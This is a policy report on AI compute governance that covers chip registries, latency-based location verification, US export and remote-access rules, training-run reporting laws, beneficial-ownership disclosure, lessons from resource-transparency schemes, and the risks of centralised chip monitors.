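The government depended heavily on the data centre, and a ransomware attack on it in June 2024 disrupted more than 200 public agencies. The officials used their control of the contract to enrich themselves, but there is no sign that they tried to use the agencies' dependence to gain political power. The case resembles ordinary corruption in road building or medicine purchasing, where large public contracts also give officials a chance to steal. It also shows that courts and investigators can stop such schemes when they are independent of the officials involved.

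### Which links have appeared?

| Case | What the holder gained | What that bought | Rules broken | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI super PACs | Donations, mostly not from rent | Access and attention | Alleged disclosure breach | Voters, employees, rival donors |
| Share of chip sales | Perhaps $600 million in the best quarter | Nothing beyond public revenue | Disputed | Congress, China's refusal to buy |
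| Gulf chips | Influence over buyers; alleged private benefit | No exchange shown | Alleged conflict of interest, denied | Congress, the press |
| Export controls | Bargaining power | Slower AI development in China | None shown | Congress, other sources of compute |
| Cursor | Bargaining power | Stronger contract terms | None shown | Other suppliers |
| Indonesian tender | Kickbacks | Private enrichment | Yes | Investigators, courts |

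Control of AI inputs has produced income and bargaining power, and people with large stakes in AI have spent money on politics. But no holder in these cases used rent from AI inputs to buy political protection that made its control harder to remove. The H200 decision comes closest, because Nvidia earned rent from its chips, lobbied for permission to sell more of them and got it. The permission opened a market but did not protect Nvidia from competitors, and China soon limited the permission's value.

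This is weak evidence that the loop will never form. The large AI profits are only a few years old, and the oil studies suggest that income may take much longer to entrench anyone. Successful influence can also be hard to see, since there is no vote to record when legislators are too afraid to introduce a bill. The most worrying sign so far is legal rather than financial. A president found a way to charge for exceptions to his own restrictions, and the companies that pay have little reason to take him to court.

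## Can control of AI inputs be traced and monitored, and by whom?

Courts, legislatures and voters can object to the misuse of AI inputs only if they know who controls them. Export licences, for example, are normally confidential. The number of chips the Commerce Department had approved for China became public only because the chairman of a House committee released the records in November 2026. They showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Control of compute can be traced by following the chips, the computing that customers rent, or the money.

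### Sales records and a registry of owners

A chip maker's sales records show who first bought each chip, but not who has it after a resale. Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggled chips usually pass through a shell company or distributor in a third country. This intermediary, which the seller still has on record as the owner, imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

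A registry would also record later owners, much as governments register cars. Modern AI chips make this easier because each contains a secret key that can be used to verify its identity. If a country's customs records showed imports of 50,000 chips but its registry listed owners for only 46,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 4,000. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining a central registry with location checks. Without location checks, an owner could sell a chip and remain registered as its owner.

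No government has published a registry of AI chips, and even a complete one would reveal little about who uses the chips, since most AI developers rent them. Malaysia has taken a step towards a registry. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Employees may know things that the records don't show. In May the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling and sent it to the House, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

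### What signal delay can prove

To check where a chip is, a trusted server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. In general, a round trip of t milliseconds means the chip is within about 100 × t km of the server.

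Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets a response from them in 4 milliseconds. The chips must be within 400 km of the server. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow answer proves much less about where a chip is, because detours, busy routers and the chip's own processing all add delay. A chip in the next building could take 30 milliseconds to answer. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. However, radio links and lasers in space carry signals faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious regulator would assume that speed and conclude only that a chip answering in 10 milliseconds is within 1,500 km, since the signal has to travel both ways.

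IAPS considers this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, since a false radio signal can fool a GPS receiver. It estimates that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide. For 500 servers, $1 million is $2,000 per server, which might cover renting a small server for a few years but would not cover staff to investigate the results.

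The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

The check also works only while a chip is running and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that it therefore reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors can visit in person or ask for a live video tour, though an owner might stage the video or generate it with AI. IAPS suggests using delay checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. If 300 of 10,000 registered chips don't respond to a weekly check, some have probably broken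 down or gone into storage, so the missing responses justify a visit but don't prove smuggling.

Nvidia's tool for locating chips, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 of the millions the company has sold. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use the tool so that they can show American auditors where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The company gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, did not say what would happen to customers who failed to comply.

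### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such checks by law on advanced chips that leave the United States. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act will probably become law, but it had not by early December.

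The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or some way of monitoring a company's inventory. It lists signal checks, on-site audits and certificates from American-headquartered companies among the acceptable methods. An audit shows where the chips were on the day of the visit, and a certificate depends on the honesty of the company that signs it. The bill would also require chip makers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users.

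Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements but never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia has since announced a version of this tracking.

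### Checking who rents the chips

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. Banks have long had to check who their customers are, and an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires something similar of data centres.

The US Commerce Department's export rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies from China or certain other countries. A customer's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train models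 on behalf of such companies.

"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as many at the end of 2025.

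Data centres have to find out who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. If a data centre refuses to share this information, its supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. In five countries where the American government sees a high risk of diversion, shipments to American-owned companies need no licence but must be reported every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the chips' model, number and destination, and the ultimate parent of each company involved. These reports come close to a registry for part of the trade, though the government does not have to publish them.

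The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of data centres that share workloads. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to consider commenting on both the limit and how the government adds sites together. A customer who rents smaller amounts from several unrelated providers may stay below the limit, because no provider sees the total.

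The Commerce Department may also lack the authority for part of the rule. It used to tell cloud companies that providing computing capacity did not count as an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress had not passed the bill when the department issued the rule.

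### Reports on large training runs

Governments can also ask developers to report their largest models. The computing used in training is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 100,000 would perform 10²⁶ in about a month.

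| Law | Who has to report | What the authorities learn | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | That the model exists, and how much compute its training took | Reporting duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Serious safety incidents and, from the larger companies, summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
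| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Lau and colleagues describe a bill that would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

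These laws are mainly about dangerous models, so they miss some of what matters for control. A company could own a fifth of the world's compute and report nothing under them if it used the chips to run other developers' models. The laws also don't require a developer to say who in the company can use its best system, and for what. California's summaries of internal risks come closest to this, but the developer writes them itself.

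### The people behind the companies

A company that owns chips may be owned through a chain of other companies in several countries. A register of beneficial owners is meant to identify the people at the end of that chain. Britain has had a public register since 2016, which generally covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or has significant influence over it by other means. If five relatives hold 20% each, none passes the 25% test, although together they own the whole company. They should be listed if they act together, but the register relies heavily on companies to disclose this.

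Disclosure did affect behaviour in one part of the British system. People with something to hide had favoured Scottish limited partnerships, which became subject to similar rules in 2017. The campaign group Global Witness found that registrations of new partnerships then fell by about 80% from their peak. Some users probably stopped, and others may have moved to countries that required less disclosure.

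Other governments have scaled back their registers of company owners. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that public access to such registers violated owners' privacy, so EU countries now generally limit access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and investigators. The United States began collecting owners' names in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies created in the country. Leading the Future routed its money through new Delaware corporations, which would therefore not have to name their owners to the Treasury. The chip rule is meant to identify a customer's parent company, but someone who controls chips through an American shell company may not appear in any register.

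### Contracts and public income

A long-term contract can give a developer control of chips it doesn't own. American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of their revenue, but not to name that customer. Some companies name their largest customers anyway, as CoreWeave named Microsoft before going public in 2025. A rule for large compute contracts could require disclosure of both parties' names, the amount of computing, the length of the agreement, and any right to cut the customer off or give it priority. Those rights matter most for tracing control and are usually the hardest to find.

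Government income from AI poses a similar problem. Taxes, tariffs, dividends and licence fees may all go to different offices, and some may bypass the budget. Such amounts can be large. In 2011 the International Monetary Fund reported that it could not account for $32 billion of Angola's public money from the previous few years. Much of it later turned out to have paid for projects that the state oil company carried out outside the budget. No country yet publishes a full account of its income from AI, but oil and mining countries have tried for two decades to publish their income from those industries.

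### How mineral disclosure turned out

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) began in 2003 and has more than 50 member countries. Companies report what they pay a government for oil, gas and minerals, the government reports what it receives, and an independent administrator compares the two. If companies report $900 million and the government $840 million, someone has to explain the $60 million difference. Nigeria's EITI office said its audits for 1999 to 2008 had uncovered $9.8 billion owed to the state, of which it recovered $2.4 billion.

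Broader effects are harder to find. In 2016, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues found that the first 16 countries to meet the EITI's standard did no better on most measures of governance and development than they had before, or than other countries did. In 2017, Elissaios Papyrakis and colleagues found that membership seemed to protect mineral-rich countries from rising corruption. Governments choose whether to join, so members may differ from other countries in ways that neither study fully accounts for.

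Rulers with the most to hide can also stay out of the EITI. Equatorial Guinea, where President Obiang's circle controls the oil money, lost its candidate status in 2010. Azerbaijan left in 2017 after the EITI's board suspended it over restrictions on campaign groups. Since 2021, members have had to publish new contracts with oil and mining companies, a rule that governments could copy for compute contracts.

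The Kimberley Process, which started in 2003, requires governments to certify that rough diamonds have not financed rebels. Christine Binzel, Dietmar Fehr and Andreas Link found that conflict declined in African areas likely to contain river diamonds. But civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had ended in 2002, which makes it harder to tell how much the certificates contributed. Smuggling continued after the scheme suspended the Central African Republic in 2013. In 2014, United Nations investigators estimated that 140,000 carats had left the country illegally since the suspension.

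The Kimberley Process's worst failure came from its definition of a conflict diamond, which covers only diamonds that finance rebels. Human Rights Watch reported that Zimbabwe's army killed more than 200 people when it took over the Marange diamond fields in 2008. The scheme still allowed exports from Marange in 2011, and Global Witness, which had helped create it, left in protest. American chip monitoring has a similar gap because it is aimed at smugglers and foreign rivals, and would not detect an American official or executive who used lawfully owned chips to take power.

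In 2010, the US Congress required listed companies to investigate whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. The Government Accountability Office estimated that 67% of the companies that filed the first reports, in 2014, could not determine where their minerals came from. None could say whether the minerals had financed armed groups.

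Some buyers avoided the region, and the Congolese government suspended mining in the east for six months. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt estimated in 2018 that in areas with an average number of gold mines, the law increased the incidence of battles by 44% and looting by 51%. One likely reason is that armed groups moved towards gold, which is easier to smuggle. The Enough Project, which had campaigned for the law, reported in 2014 that armed groups had left about two-thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines surveyed. In 2024, the GAO reported no evidence that the law had reduced violence overall.

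### When disclosure changes conduct

These schemes produced much information, but it changed behaviour mainly where someone had both a reason and the means to act on it. Since the mid-2010s, European oil and mining companies have had to publish what they pay each foreign government. Thomas Rauter found in 2020 that these companies then paid host governments more than competitors that did not have to disclose their payments. The disclosing companies also invested less and won fewer licences, losing some business to those competitors.

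A field experiment in Mozambique shows why it matters who receives information. After companies discovered a large gas field, Alex Armand and colleagues studied 206 communities and gave some of them information about the discovery. Local leaders tried to capture more of the benefits for themselves when only they received it. When ordinary residents were also informed, people became more involved in local decisions and violence fell.

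Confidential reports about compute could have the first effect if they go only to officials who might want to use the chips themselves. Courts, legislators from several parties and outside researchers would need to see at least some of the information. The mineral schemes also suggest that activity is likely to move to whatever monitors don't measure. If a government tracked only large training runs, for example, a developer might put more of its compute into running models.

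### Warning signs

Most of the dangers described so far would leave some trace before anyone gained lasting control. 80,000 Hours imagines several of them together in its story about the Apex AI merger, in which AI companies also provide most federal revenue and only people with the right connections can use the best systems. The table lists four signs that could be measured, each with a recent figure or example and an innocent explanation.

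| Sign | What to measure | Recent figure or example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rising share of compute | The largest owner's share of the world's AI compute | Google, 25% at the end of 2025 | One large order arrived early |
| Exclusive internal access | Time between first internal use of a model and its release, and who can use it meanwhile | Anthropic's staff used better models than its customers in 2026 | Safety testing takes time |
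| Public income outside the budget | AI fees and dividends that go to funds the legislature doesn't control | The American charge on chips for China goes to the Treasury, so it doesn't count | An independent savings fund that publishes its accounts |
| Hidden owners | Share of chips with no identifiable final owner | Epoch AI could not assign about a quarter of Nvidia compute to named owners | Many small companies that nobody has counted |

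A single warning sign is weak evidence, but several together would be more worrying. Suppose a developer's share of compute rises from 10% to 25% in a year, while it stops releasing its best models and gives the head of state's office special access. Each step might have a good commercial or safety reason, but together they would give a few people a capability that nobody outside could check.

Agreeing in advance on how large a change should trigger an inquiry would help, because otherwise a powerful company can always argue that this year is exceptional. In the Apex story, the public relies on the companies' own AI systems to interpret the news. To avoid similar dependence, investigators would do better to check their conclusions with models from several developers.

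### The monitor as a new chokepoint

Monitoring creates its own danger, because whoever can see all the compute and switch it off could control everyone who depends on it. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that states can use the hubs of a network both to watch others and to cut them off. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 European sanctions forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, which damaged Iran's trade.

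The Chip Security Act would only help locate chips. Nothing in the bill requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify that it has a licence before operating.

Whoever issued the licences could then stop chips already in use abroad as quickly as a cloud company can cut off a customer. Kellerman asks in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* whether the rest of the world could accept that risk. Governments that could not accept it would have another reason to buy Chinese chips, which American monitoring would not cover.

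Nvidia may already have some power to monitor and restrict chips it has sold. According to AI Frontiers, the company could add location checks by updating the chips' built-in software. It might be able to add restrictions the same way, though owners can refuse an update as long as their chips work without it.

### Four possible monitors

| Monitor | What it can see | Can it cut off compute? | Main danger |
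|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Licences, locations and customers | Yes, if the law gives it the power | Officials use it for themselves or favour companies |
| International body | Whatever its members let it inspect | Only if its members agree | Powerful members dominate or block it |
| Several independent monitors | Part of the picture each | Only if enough of them agree | One government influences them all |
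| Public datasets | What is visible from outside | No | Errors and missing sites |

A national regulator can act fastest, since it already issues licences and can punish those who lie to it. But it is closest to the people whose power it might need to limit. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce officials. The department says it followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed says it obeys export laws. Even if both are right, outsiders could not check until journalists reported the case.

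An international body would be harder for a single ruler to control. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but it can't shut down a reactor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research on verification now could make future AI agreements cheaper to check and less of a security risk for their signatories. Countries have some reason to fear that risk, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

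Another option is to require several organisations to approve any order to switch off chips. Suppose five monitors each have a 10% chance of falling under improper control, and an order needs approval from three of them. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single monitor. If the same president appoints all five, the risks are not independent and the 0.9% figure does not hold. The benefit of dividing control is also a reason to keep the power to switch off chips away from whoever collects the location data.

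Public datasets carry the least risk of this kind, because the people who compile them can't give anyone orders. Anyone can buy satellite images, which the Federation of American Scientists recommends as one of several ways to check compliance with future AI agreements. But Epoch AI's survey of data centres still covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and no public dataset shows which customer is using which chips.

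Four groups could share the work of tracking AI chips. A national regulator could keep the detailed records, independent monitors could audit both the records and the regulator, and researchers could publish totals and compare them with satellite images. Countries would need an international body once they wanted to check each other's chips. None of these tasks requires switching chips off remotely. A regulator that found smuggled chips could still seize them if they were in its territory, or refuse to approve further sales to the buyer if they were abroad.

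### Privacy and trade secrets

Data-centre owners object that monitoring would expose their customers and plans. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks don't have to involve government surveillance, because companies would prove where their chips are. A delay check reveals a chip's identity and approximate distance, but not the data or model on it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit any tracking feature built into chips. The risk depends on the design, since a feature that only responds to a server's queries gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts commands to slow or stop the chip.

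Publishing totals instead of raw records makes trade secrets easier to protect. A regulator could publish each large owner's compute six months late, rounded to the nearest 100,000 H100-equivalents. These figures would be accurate enough to show a sharp rise in one company's share, but competitors would learn little they can't already estimate. Prices and customers' names could stay confidential unless a single contract covered a large part of a country's compute. For more sensitive questions, Harack discusses confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while chips process it. This might let an inspector confirm that a developer had followed a rule without the inspector seeing the developer's model.

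Fleet Intelligence is the tracking system now spreading fastest. A program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia, which has the greatest market power in AI chips, may thus learn where its customers keep their chips and how well the chips are running, while the customers' competitors and the public learn nothing. An independent operator could instead run the servers that check the chips' locations and tell Nvidia only when a chip failed the check.
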